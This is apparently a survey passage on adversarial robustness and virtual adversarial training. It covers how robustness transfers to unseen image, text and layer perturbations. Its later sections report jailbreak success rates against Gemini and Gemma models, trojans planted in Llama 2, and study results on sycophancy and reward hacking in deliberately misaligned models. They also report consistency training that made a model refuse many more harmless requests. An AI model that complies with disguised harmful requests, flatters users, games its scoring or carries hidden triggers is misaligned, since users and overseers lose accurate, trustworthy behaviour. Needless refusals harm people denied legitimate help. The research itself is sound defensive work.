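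Averages understate the effect of the text attack, because it rewrote only 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes. Llama 3.1-8B, a language model, classified 65.7% of Cora's test nodes correctly before the attack and 40.2% after 40% of them had been rewritten. If Llama had misclassified every rewritten node and the rest had been unaffected, its accuracy would have been about 39.4%. The attack therefore succeeded on nearly every node it rewrote. Some of the new errors may not be real mistakes, though. The attack used another language model to rewrite each text so that its predicted class would change, and a thoroughly rewritten abstract may describe a different field.

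The stronger language models lost less accuracy to edge changes but more to rewritten text, because they relied more on the text. Three of the four models that read the graph as words lost almost none of their accuracy on average to edge changes, but over 22% of it to rewritten text. Vicuna-7B, the weakest of the four on clean graphs, lost 13% to edge changes and 16% to rewritten text.

Zhang and colleagues also applied existing graph defences to these models. The defences didn't consistently improve robustness, and some lowered accuracy on clean or attacked graphs.

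## When does the robustness fail to carry over to unseen perturbation types?

Robustness often fails to carry over when a new perturbation is larger than those in training, is limited by a different norm, or alters something other than the numbers perturbed in training. It can also fail when the data themselves change. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained an MNIST network against $L_2$ perturbations of length up to 2. The network had 71.8% accuracy under $L_2$ attacks of that size, but 0.4% under attacks that could change every pixel by up to 0.3. It kept 68.0% accuracy under $L_1$ attacks, which limit the total size of the pixel changes, although its training hadn't included those either.

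Like most of the evidence on transfer, these results come from adversarial training with true labels, so they bear on VAT only indirectly.

### What the penalty covers

VAT's penalty limits how much the output changes under perturbations inside the ball, around inputs like those in training, and only as far as the search finds the worst perturbation. Let $D(r)$ be the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs. If a new family of changes $S$ lies entirely inside the ball, its worst member can do no more damage than the worst perturbation in the ball:

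$$S\subseteq\{r:\|r\|_2\le\epsilon\}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{r\in S}D(r)\;\le\;\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon}D(r).$$

If part of $S$ lies outside the ball, the penalty puts no limit on what that part can do.

Changes that look harmless can easily fall outside the perturbation radius. A person would barely notice if 0.1 were added to all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. But this change has an $L_2$ length of $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$, and the radius in VAT's comparison with random perturbations on MNIST was 2. (White pixels can't get brighter, but even if 200 pixels were already white, the length would be 2.4.) In the $L_\infty$ norm, the same change has a size of 0.1, well inside the radius of 0.3 common in MNIST tests.

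A change outside the ball doesn't necessarily alter the prediction. Take a logistic model with one weight per pixel, and suppose that its prediction for some digit survives every perturbation of length 2. Its score must then be at least $2\|w\|_2$ from zero. Brightening shifts the score by

$$2.8\,\|w\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the direction in which all pixels brighten equally. This can flip the prediction only if $\cos\theta$ is above 0.71 in absolute value. If the weights point in a random direction, $\cos\theta$ is typically around 0.04, so brightening is dangerous only for a model that is unusually sensitive to overall brightness. An attacker who is free to choose the direction can line the perturbation up with the weights and get the full effect of its length.

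Real networks follow this linear rule only roughly, but it still gives a reason to expect some transfer to perturbations outside the ball, especially those not chosen to do damage. The table lists the conditions that make failure more likely and the evidence for each.

| Difference from training | Example | Evidence that robustness can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Larger change of the same kind | A longer perturbation | Follows from the penalty, which sets no limit outside the ball |
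| Different norm | $L_\infty$ instead of $L_2$ | Proof in a simple model for $L_\infty$ and $L_1$; experiments on images |
| Change made in another space | Rotated image, swapped word, added edge | Proof in a similar model for rotations; experiments for the others |
| Different data | Sketches instead of photographs | Experiments |

### A trade-off that no training method can remove

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some classification problems, robustness to one kind of perturbation rules out robustness to another. In their example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature, $x_0$, usually equals the label. Each of the other $d$ features is weak, with a mean of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small, and a standard deviation of 1. With 900 weak features and $\eta=0.1$, each one is nearly useless alone, but their sum has a mean of $90y$ and a standard deviation of 30, so its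 sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

An $L_\infty$ attacker who may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.2, can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.1 to $-0.1$. The weak features together then look exactly like those of the other class, but the attacker can't reverse $x_0$. An $L_1$ attacker whose changes may total up to 2 can move $x_0$ from 1 to $-1$, but can shift the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

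The proof takes any classifier and considers two probabilities:

- $a$ is the probability that it answers $+1$ when $x_0$ comes from class $+1$ and the weak features come from class $-1$.
- $b$ is the probability that it answers $+1$ when $x_0$ comes from class $-1$ and the weak features come from class $+1$.

The $L_\infty$ attacker gives each input the weak features of the wrong class. The classifier is then right with probability $a$ on inputs of class $+1$ and $1-b$ on inputs of class $-1$. The $L_1$ attacker gives each input the wrong $x_0$ instead, which makes these probabilities $b$ and $1-a$. The two accuracies are therefore

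$$\tfrac12(1+a-b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12(1+b-a),$$

and they add up to exactly 1. These attackers may not even have chosen the worst perturbations available to them, so a classifier with 90% accuracy under all permitted $L_\infty$ perturbations can have at most 10% under all permitted $L_1$ perturbations.

The proof makes no assumption about training, so it also covers VAT. VAT's $L_2$ ball lies between the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ cases. In the example with 900 weak features, an $L_2$ perturbation of length 2 can reverse $x_0$, but it can shift the sum of the weak features by at most $2\times\sqrt{900}=60$. A classifier that uses this sum would still give the right label about 84% of the time. A classifier that resists $L_2$ perturbations would therefore do best to rely on the weak features, which protects it from the $L_1$ attacker but exposes it to the $L_\infty$ attacker.

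Another theorem covers small rotations and shifts of an image. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move $x_0$ to any of $N$ positions. A classifier that ignores those positions and adds up the remaining weak features is robust to the move, but an $L_\infty$ attacker can defeat it. A classifier that relies on $x_0$ resists small $L_\infty$ perturbations but can't reliably locate $x_0$ after it moves. The average error over the two attacks is at least $1/2-O(1/\sqrt N)$, which approaches the error rate of random guessing as $N$ grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N=49$.

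Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. A real image may contain features that are hard to alter with any of these perturbation types.

### The trade-off in trained networks

To test whether real networks behave similarly, Tramèr and Boneh trained several MNIST networks, each on one kind of perturbation, and attacked every network with every kind. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on 1,000 test digits. A digit counts as correct only if every attack of that kind failed.

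| Training | $L_\infty$ attack, 0.3 | $L_1$ attack, 10 | $L_2$ attack, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| On $L_\infty$ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| On $L_1$ | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| On $L_2$ | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

Robustness carried over well between $L_1$ and $L_2$ perturbations, but hardly at all between either of them and $L_\infty$. This is less surprising when the perturbations are compared by $L_2$ length. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an $L_2$ length of 8.4, over four times the radius used in $L_2$ training. A perturbation within an $L_1$ radius of 10 has an $L_2$ length of at most about 3.2, because no pixel can change by more than 1.

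The $L_\infty$-trained network's training included much longer perturbations than the $L_2$ attack allowed, so length doesn't explain why it failed. Those training perturbations never changed a pixel by more than 0.3, whereas an $L_2$ perturbation of length 2 can turn four pixels from black to white.

Gradient-based attacks alone would have missed this failure. Under gradient-based $L_2$ attacks, the $L_\infty$-trained network appeared to have 78% accuracy, higher than the network trained on $L_2$ perturbations. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions, reduced this to 14%. Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the network's first layer, which had learned filters that respond only once a pixel's value passes 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so brightening them slightly has no effect on these filters and the gradient gives the attack no direction. Such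 gradient masking can easily be mistaken for transfer, so a claim that VAT protects against a new norm would need support from attacks that don't rely on gradients.

On CIFAR-10, robustness transferred better from $L_1$ to $L_\infty$ perturbations than the reverse. A network trained on $L_1$ perturbations had 66.2% accuracy under $L_1$ attacks and 53.4% under $L_\infty$ attacks of size 4/255. One trained on those $L_\infty$ perturbations had 71.0% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks but only 16.4% under $L_1$ attacks. A network with ordinary training had 0% accuracy under both.

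Rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels reduced the accuracy of $L_\infty$-trained networks to about 0.2% on MNIST and about 9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 0% and 5.9% after ordinary training. Training on rotations and shifts gave no protection against $L_\infty$ noise on either dataset.

An attacker can also make a new perturbation type by combining two familiar ones. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on both $L_\infty$ noise and rotations. It had 83.8% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one for each digit, but 62.6% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with weaker noise. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing $L_\infty$ with $L_1$ noise lowered it less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their proof that, for linear classifiers, mixing two such norms gives the attacker no advantage over choosing the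 better one.

### Snow, warping and other changes to images

Many changes to an image are not naturally described as small pixel noise. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* that training against elastic warping, which bends an image slightly, transferred poorly to other perturbations and sometimes made a network more vulnerable to them. They recommend testing each perturbation type over a wide range of sizes. An early version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) gives a reason to do so: a network trained on $L_2$ perturbations seemed to resist warping when the distortion was small, but lost this protection at larger sizes.

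The attacks in that paper search for the most damaging settings of an image transformation. An attack $A$ turns an image $x$ into

$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,$$

where $\delta$ might hold the intensity of each snowflake drawn over a photograph. The limit applies to $\delta$, so a small $\delta$ can still change many pixels by a large amount. VAT's ball, by contrast, limits the pixel changes themselves.

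The early version trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them on six attacks not used in training: $L_1$ noise, warping, JPEG compression, fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped pattern). The scores compare a network's accuracy under each attack with that of networks trained against the same attack, and 100 means equal accuracy. The radii are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | $L_\infty$ score | $L_2$ score | Average score, six unseen attacks |
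|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| On $L_\infty$ | 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| On $L_\infty$ | 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| On $L_\infty$ | 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| On $L_2$ | 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| On $L_2$ | 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

In these results, training on $L_2$ perturbations raised the average score on unseen attacks from 14.0 to 50.7, with substantial gains against every attack except fog. Snow, warping and Gabor noise are very different from $L_2$ noise, so the network must have learned more than how to resist one kind of pixel change.

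Training with a larger radius didn't always help. Raising the $L_\infty$ radius from 4 to 16 improved the $L_\infty$ score by 17 points but lowered the average on unseen attacks by about 5. A researcher who tested only $L_\infty$ attacks would therefore have picked the network that generalised less well. Lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the decline, because the network trained at the largest $L_2$ radius had the lowest clean accuracy in the table and still scored 50.5.

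Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) designed 18 new attacks for a later and much larger version, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Their main score is the average accuracy under eight of these attacks. They tested on ImageNet and checked with human volunteers that the distorted images still showed the same objects. The table gives percentages for ResNet-50, a standard image network. The "kaleidoscope" attack overlays coloured polygons, "wood" overlays rings like those in timber, and "glitch" shifts the colours in horizontal bars.

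| Attack | Ordinary training | On $L_\infty$, 8/255 | On $L_2$, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Warping | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixelation | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor noise | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Average | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

Both kinds of training gave weak protection against most of the attacks and almost none against coloured polygons. Clean accuracy also fell, from 76.1% to 54.5% with $L_\infty$ training and to 56.1% with $L_2$ training.

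Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $L_2$ training as the stronger baseline, but on ResNet-50 its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the averages are 10.4% for $L_\infty$ and 10.2% for $L_2$. Geometry plausibly explains the advantage on JPEG. The attack perturbs the numbers that describe each small block of the compressed image. Converting these back into pixels roughly preserves the $L_2$ length of a perturbation but can concentrate it in a few pixels. An $L_2$ ball may therefore cover much of the range of perturbations the attack can produce, while an $L_\infty$ ball doesn't.

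A network can also resist other changes without being robust inside the ball. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network, had 0% accuracy under $L_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255 but 19.2% on the eight unseen attacks, more than both adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. It is also larger and was trained on more images, so this is weak evidence about the value of adversarial training. In a fairer comparison, between two ConvNeXt networks of about the same size, average accuracy on the unseen attacks was 9.7% with ordinary training and 22.3% with $L_\infty$ training.

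In an experiment much closer to VAT, Kaufmann and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, whose label-free penalty has nearly the same form as VAT's. They combined it with PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other patterns. PixMix alone averaged 15.0% accuracy on the unseen attacks, and adding TRADES at radius 8/255 raised this to 47.4%. TRADES alone averaged 41.4%.

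This is good evidence that a label-free consistency penalty can protect against perturbations outside the ball used in training. VAT would probably have less robustness to carry over, since it was already weaker inside the ball when trained with a one-step search and few labels.

### Misspelt and disguised text

Spam filters are a natural place to test unseen changes, because senders keep finding new ways to disguise words. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained BERT to detect spam text messages and then retrained it with altered copies of a tenth of the spam. They used only two alterations, inserted letters and invisible characters, and held out seven others. Unlike VAT, this method trains on altered examples with their true labels.

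The table gives the percentage of altered spam that BERT still detected. "Symbol for letter" means a swap such as 0 for o. "Foreign look-alike" means a letter from another alphabet that looks the same, such as a Cyrillic а for a Latin a. Reordering uses hidden codes to display text in a different order from how it is stored. Four of the figures for BERT trained on two alterations are calculated from reported differences.

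| Held-out alteration | No altered spam in training | Trained on two alterations | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added space | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Symbol for letter | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Replaced word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Reordering | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| Foreign look-alike | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |

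To measure transfer, Salman and colleagues compare BERT trained on two alterations with BERT trained on all nine. The model trained on two scored at most 2.3 points lower on the five alterations that resemble inserted letters, 4.0 lower on reordering and 19.8 lower on foreign look-alike characters. The researchers conclude that robustness carries over within a class of alterations but not fully to changes in how the text is encoded.

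Undefended BERT already detected at least 94% of the spam with the five similar alterations, so there was little room for a large shortfall. Foreign look-alikes remained the largest weakness, but they also showed the most transfer. Training on two unrelated alterations recovered 38 of the 58 points that full training gained on them, or about two-thirds, but only half of the gain on added spaces. The smaller differences may be due to chance, because the test used only a few hundred messages.

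These detection rates may also overstate robustness. The researchers describe testing retrained BERT on altered messages they had generated earlier, so an attacker who adapted to the retrained model might evade detection more often. The rates cover only spam, so a model can raise them by labelling more messages as spam. BERT trained on all nine alterations wrongly flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages, up from 0.30% before retraining.

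The numbers don't apply to VAT, because its training would include none of these alterations. A single unusual character can make the tokenizer replace a familiar token with several unrelated ones. Like a swapped word, this may well move the embeddings outside the ball within which VAT perturbs them.

### Perturbing a different layer

The same kind of perturbation can count as unseen if it enters the network at a different point. In *Where to Defend?*, Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that compresses a sentence, sends it over a noisy channel and reconstructs it at the other end. They trained versions with $L_\infty$ perturbations at different layers, then attacked each version at each layer with perturbations of the same size. The training uses the true words as targets, so it is related to FreeLB rather than VAT.

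The table gives approximate BLEU scores for sentences from the European Parliament. BLEU measures how well the words of the reconstruction match the original, and the best possible score is 1. The encoder is the part of the network that processes the embeddings before compression. Two of the scores for attacks at an untrained layer are calculated from reported differences.

| Perturbations in training | Attack on embeddings | Attack on encoder output |
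|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| On embeddings | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| On encoder output | 0.27 | 0.64 |

Training on embedding perturbations protected the encoder output even better than training on perturbations of the encoder output itself. But under an embedding attack, the network defended at the encoder output scored 0.44 lower than the undefended one, and 0.59 lower on sentences from the British Parliament. Part of this loss comes from poorer performance in general, since the defence also lowered the score on unperturbed European sentences by 0.26. With a more heavily distorted channel, both the gains and the losses were much smaller.

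The order of the layers may explain this result. A perturbation of the embeddings passes through the whole network, so training on it can adjust every later layer. Training that perturbs only the encoder output does not push the encoder to damp changes in its own input. The encoder might even learn to produce larger outputs, which would make a perturbation of fixed size matter less there. This could amplify changes to the embeddings. Slim and colleagues leave tests of amplification to future work.

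VAT for text perturbs the embeddings, which is the more favourable position in these results. But the results are for reconstruction. When Slim and colleagues turned the network into a sentiment classifier, three of the four defences made it give the same answer to every sentence. With the fourth defence, which perturbed the compressed signal, the classifier was less accurate under an embedding attack than the undefended one, by 5 to 11 points on SST-2 and about 31 points on Yelp reviews. The perturbations may have been too large for this task, and Slim and colleagues suggest that smaller ones might stop the classifier from giving the same answer every time. They attacked only the network's internal numbers, so their results don't show how the defences handle changed words.

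### From photographs to sketches

Data can change without an attacker. Lamb, Ozair and colleagues (2019) tested VAT on such a shift in *SketchTransfer*. They trained networks on labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested how well they classified quick hand-drawn sketches of the same kinds of object. The test had nine classes because the sketch collection contained no deer.

Lamb and colleagues also trained some of the networks on 90,000 unlabelled sketches. They applied VAT's penalty either to the photographs or to these sketches, using a one-step gradient search. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on test sketches over two runs. All four networks use instance normalisation, which rescales the features of each image separately.

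| Training | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 35.8 ± 1.6 |
| Labelled photographs, with VAT on the photographs | 37.7 ± 1.4 |
| Labelled photographs, with VAT on unlabelled sketches | 41.2 ± 0.5 |
| Labelled sketches, with VAT and a further regulariser | 87.3 ± 0.5 |

VAT on photographs raised accuracy by about two points, but with only two runs this gain can't be distinguished from chance. The penalty made the network more stable to small changes in each photograph, but a sketch lacks a photograph's colour, texture and background, so it differs by far more than those small changes. Instance normalisation appeared to help much more, since a network without it scored 23.3%.

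VAT was originally used to learn from unlabelled examples, and applying its penalty to unlabelled sketches gave a clearer gain of about five points. But a network trained only on photographs misclassified nearly two-thirds of the sketches, so the penalty was probably stabilising wrong predictions for many of them.

The best system without sketch labels combined VAT with several other methods for adapting to new data and reached 58.9% accuracy. Lamb and colleagues didn't test that combination without VAT, so VAT's share of the gain is unknown. Their experiments measure ordinary accuracy on new data, not accuracy under attack.

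## Can the penalty be widened to cover more kinds of change?

Researchers have widened VAT's penalty by replacing the ball around each input with other sets of changes, but this doesn't reliably make models robust to changes outside the new set. Google DeepMind trained its language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to disguised harmful requests as it does to plain ones, which cut the success rate of one collection of disguised requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. In a 2026 test on Gemma 3 27B, another Google model, the same kind of training, aimed at a different problem, raised the success rate of disguised harmful requests from 49% to 87%.

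Three earlier extensions, published between 2018 and 2021, kept VAT's label-free penalty and changed only the perturbations. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, and almost all measure accuracy on clean test data.

### Directions along and away from the data

A ball extends equally in all directions, but real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often assume that these images lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. In *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018) argue that a classifier's output should vary smoothly along this surface and be unaffected by noise that pushes an image off it. They therefore use one penalty for perturbations along the surface (tangent) and another for perturbations at right angles to it (normal).

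A generative model supplies the surface. It turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image. Let $J$ be the table of how fast each pixel changes with each number in the code. A small change $\eta$ in the code then moves the image by about $J\eta$, and the tangent search becomes

$$\max_{\eta}\;\tfrac12\,\eta^{\top}J^{\top}HJ\,\eta\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \eta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\eta\le\epsilon^2,$$

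where $H$ is the same Hessian as in VAT. Each round of the search has three steps:

1. Multiply $\eta$ by $J^{\top}HJ$, using backpropagation to avoid building the matrices.
2. Solve $J^{\top}J\mu = v$, where $v$ is the result of step 1. This corrects for the fact that some numbers in the code move the image further than others. A few steps of conjugate gradient, a standard method for linear equations, are enough.
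3. Rescale $\mu$ to length 1 and use it as the next $\eta$.

The normal search should exclude every tangent direction, but this would take too much computation. Yu and colleagues only discourage overlap with the tangent perturbation they have already found, so the "normal" perturbation can still lie partly along the surface.

Their simplest experiment shows why direction can matter. The two classes form rings of radius 0.9 and 1.1 around the same centre. A perturbation of length 0.2 can carry a point straight from one ring to the other, but a perturbation of the same length along the tangent of the inner ring moves the point only 0.02 further from the centre. With six labelled points, VAT's error was 23.8%, compared with 12.5% for the new method with an estimated surface and 0% with the true one.

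The table gives test errors on images, in per cent. The number of labels is in brackets.

| Penalty | FashionMNIST (100) | SVHN (1,000) | CIFAR-10 (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 27.69 | 4.28 | 13.15 |
| Tangent only | 26.45 | 5.62 | 13.87 |
| Normal only | 27.83 | 4.05 | 15.91 |
| Both | 23.35 | 3.80 | 12.06 |

Neither penalty alone beat VAT on all three datasets, but the combination did. It has a separate radius for each direction, so it has more settings to tune than VAT. The combination widens the set of perturbations only if one of these radii is larger than VAT's, because a ball of radius $\epsilon$ already contains every tangent and normal perturbation of that length. Yu and colleagues didn't test the method under attack or on other types of perturbation.

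### Perturbing a latent code

Osada, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training*, move the ball itself into the latent space. An encoder $h$ turns the image into a latent code, the search perturbs the code, and a decoder $g$ turns the result back into an image. The penalty is

$$\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\big\|\,p\big(y\mid g(h(x)+r),\theta\big)\big].$$

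The search uses VAT's usual single round but takes the gradient with respect to the latent code. Osada and colleagues argue that VAT is limited to a very small area around each image because it relies on a local approximation. Their search uses the same approximation, so it is equally local in the latent space, but a short step there can change many pixels at once. With a latent radius of 1, the resulting images varied widely in their distance from the originals and looked realistic, whereas VAT's perturbations left visible artefacts.

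The new method's error depends heavily on the generative model. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, VAT had an error of 16.92% in the rerun. The original work had brought this down to 14.87% with a preprocessing step that the rerun left out. The new method's error was 13.90% with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image into 128 numbers, and 9.94% with Glow, a model that can reverse its encoding exactly. With shifted and flipped training images, the VAE version did worse than VAT, at 14.64% against 11.36%.

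Osada and colleagues blame the VAE's blurry reconstructions. These also undermine the search, because they usually give the divergence a slope even before any perturbation. At a probe distance of $10^{-6}$, the effect of that slope is much larger than that of the curvature VAT is meant to measure, so the search becomes an ordinary gradient step.

The method's coverage depends on what the generative model has learned. A VAE trained on ordinary photographs may have no code for a photograph overlaid with coloured polygons, and Glow's code for it may be far from the code for the original photograph. Osada and colleagues measured only clean error, so we don't know whether the more realistic perturbations protect against such changes.

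### Replacing actual words

In *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, Park, Kim and Kang (2021) replace up to a quarter of a text's tokens instead of perturbing their vectors. For each position, a pretrained language model supplies the ten tokens that best fit the context, and the method picks the one expected to change the classifier's output most.

That choice needs a gradient, which is zero at the original text. Park and colleagues get round this by sharpening the target. They raise each predicted probability to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1, and rescale the results to add up to one. At $T=0.5$, a prediction of (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.94, 0.06). The target now differs from the model's output even on the unaltered text, so the divergence $D$ between them has a slope. The search scores each candidate $w'$ for a word $w$ by

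$$\big(e(w')-e(w)\big)\cdot\nabla_{e(w)}D,$$

where $e$ gives a token's embedding, and makes all the replacements at once. With two classes, this gradient always points towards the decision boundary, so sharpening also removes VAT's problem with the perturbation's sign. But the score is a straight-line estimate over what can be a long jump between embeddings, so it may miss the worst replacement.

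On AG News with ten labels per class, BERT's accuracy was 79.4% with ordinary training, 82.3% with VAT and 86.2% with word replacement. Picking replacements at random from the same ten candidates gave 83.8%, so more of the gain came from the choice of candidates than from the search among them. With 2,500 labels per class, word replacement beat VAT by only half a percentage point.

Park and colleagues also tested on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool strong language models. These examples involve much more than swapped words, so they lie outside the search set. RoBERTa scored 49.7% with ordinary training and 57.4% with word replacement. That is only 0.3 points more than the 57.1% it scored with SMART, which uses tiny embedding perturbations and a second regularising term. All three models had also trained on labelled ANLI examples, so this is a weak test of transfer to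 an unseen kind of change.

Some replacements changed the facts. In one text, a musician's birth date changed from 4 August to 8 August. This is harmless when the task is to identify the topic. But when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, such a change can alter the correct answer, and the penalty then trains the model to ignore it.

### Perturbing hidden activations

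Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. TA-VAT does this at the embedding layer, and LAT usually does it at deeper layers. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) hope that a failure that is hard to trigger by searching over inputs may be easier to trigger by perturbing activations, so that training can remove it without anyone finding the input that causes it. They don't expect an attacker to have access to these layers.

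If $f$ is the part of the network before the chosen layer and $g$ the part after it, LAT solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The loss uses the true label $y_i$, so LAT is a form of adversarial training rather than VAT. Its search for a perturbation takes several gradient steps.

Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier with latent adversarial training (LAT) and tested it on 18 of the attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues had collected, none of which had appeared in training. They summarised each method by the area under its curve of clean against robust accuracy. LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did. The baseline was weak, however, because most versions of the pixel-trained network were less robust to these attacks than they had been before that training.

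LAT perturbed the activations near the end of this network, where only an averaging step and a linear layer remain. Suppose there are two classes and the final score is $w\cdot a+b$, where $a$ is the list of activations. The worst $L_2$ perturbation of size $\epsilon$ then lowers the score of the correct class by $\epsilon\|w\|$, so LAT in effect trains the network to have a wider margin. Any type of attack on the image has to cross that margin. But earlier layers can amplify a small change in the image, as may have happened in Slim and colleagues' network.

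LAT's advantage nearly disappeared on text. Its improvement was only 1.1% greater than embedding-space adversarial training's for a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, tested on adversarial examples written by people. The team also planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong output, and tried to remove them by training on clean data. In the language model Llama 2, LAT removed them better than embedding-space training with one dataset and worse with another. Some settings of both methods entrenched the trojans further.

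Casper and colleagues report that LAT is sensitive to which layer is perturbed. They chose the layer by comparing clean and robust performance across layers, which would be harder for a developer who doesn't know what attacks to expect. They didn't test jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model comply with requests it would normally refuse. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later variant that aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours, so the developer has to name the failure in advance.

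### The same response to an altered prompt

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind study two kinds of change to whole prompts. One wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak. The other adds a user's remark in favour of a wrong answer, which can bring out sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

Their first method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The model responds to the plain prompt before training starts, and then learns to give that response to the altered prompt. If $p_0$ is the original model, the expected loss is

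$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid\text{plain})}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\text{altered})\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big[p_0(\cdot\mid\text{plain})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\text{altered})\big]+\text{constant}.$$

The first method uses VAT's divergence with a target that stays fixed throughout training, as in the robust self-training that worked well on images. The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), minimises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, over the text that both prompts end with. Neither method searches for the worst alteration.

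| Method | What changes | How it picks the change | What the result must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | Input numbers | One-step search | Model's current output |
| Tangent-normal | Input numbers, in two sets of directions | Power iteration | Model's current output |
| Latent-space VAT | Latent code | One-step search | Model's current output |
| Discrete VAT | Up to a quarter of the tokens | Best of ten candidates per position | Model's current output, sharpened |
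| LAT | Hidden activations | Several gradient steps | True label |
| BCT | Whole prompt | Ready-made alterations | Original model's response to the plain prompt |
| ACT | Whole prompt | Ready-made alterations | Original model's activations on the plain prompt |

The next table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in per cent. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests. The requests in the last two rows look harmful but are not.

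| Measure | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the model resists the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |
| Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2 | 24.0 | 8.4 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5 | 81.4 | 77.9 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

BCT stopped most of the jailbreaks but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The increase in refusals was smaller on Gemma 3 27B, where jailbreak success on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0% and the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals.

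The jailbreak tests combined disguises from training and new ones in a single score, so they don't show how much of the protection carried over to the new disguises. The sycophancy test used new questions but the same kind of alteration as in training, a user suggesting a wrong answer.

Both methods also assume that the model already responds well to the plain prompt. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when disguised. Without such a filter, consistency training can spread bad behaviour, leaving the model stable but wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.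 But they increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

### Transfer between problems in 2026

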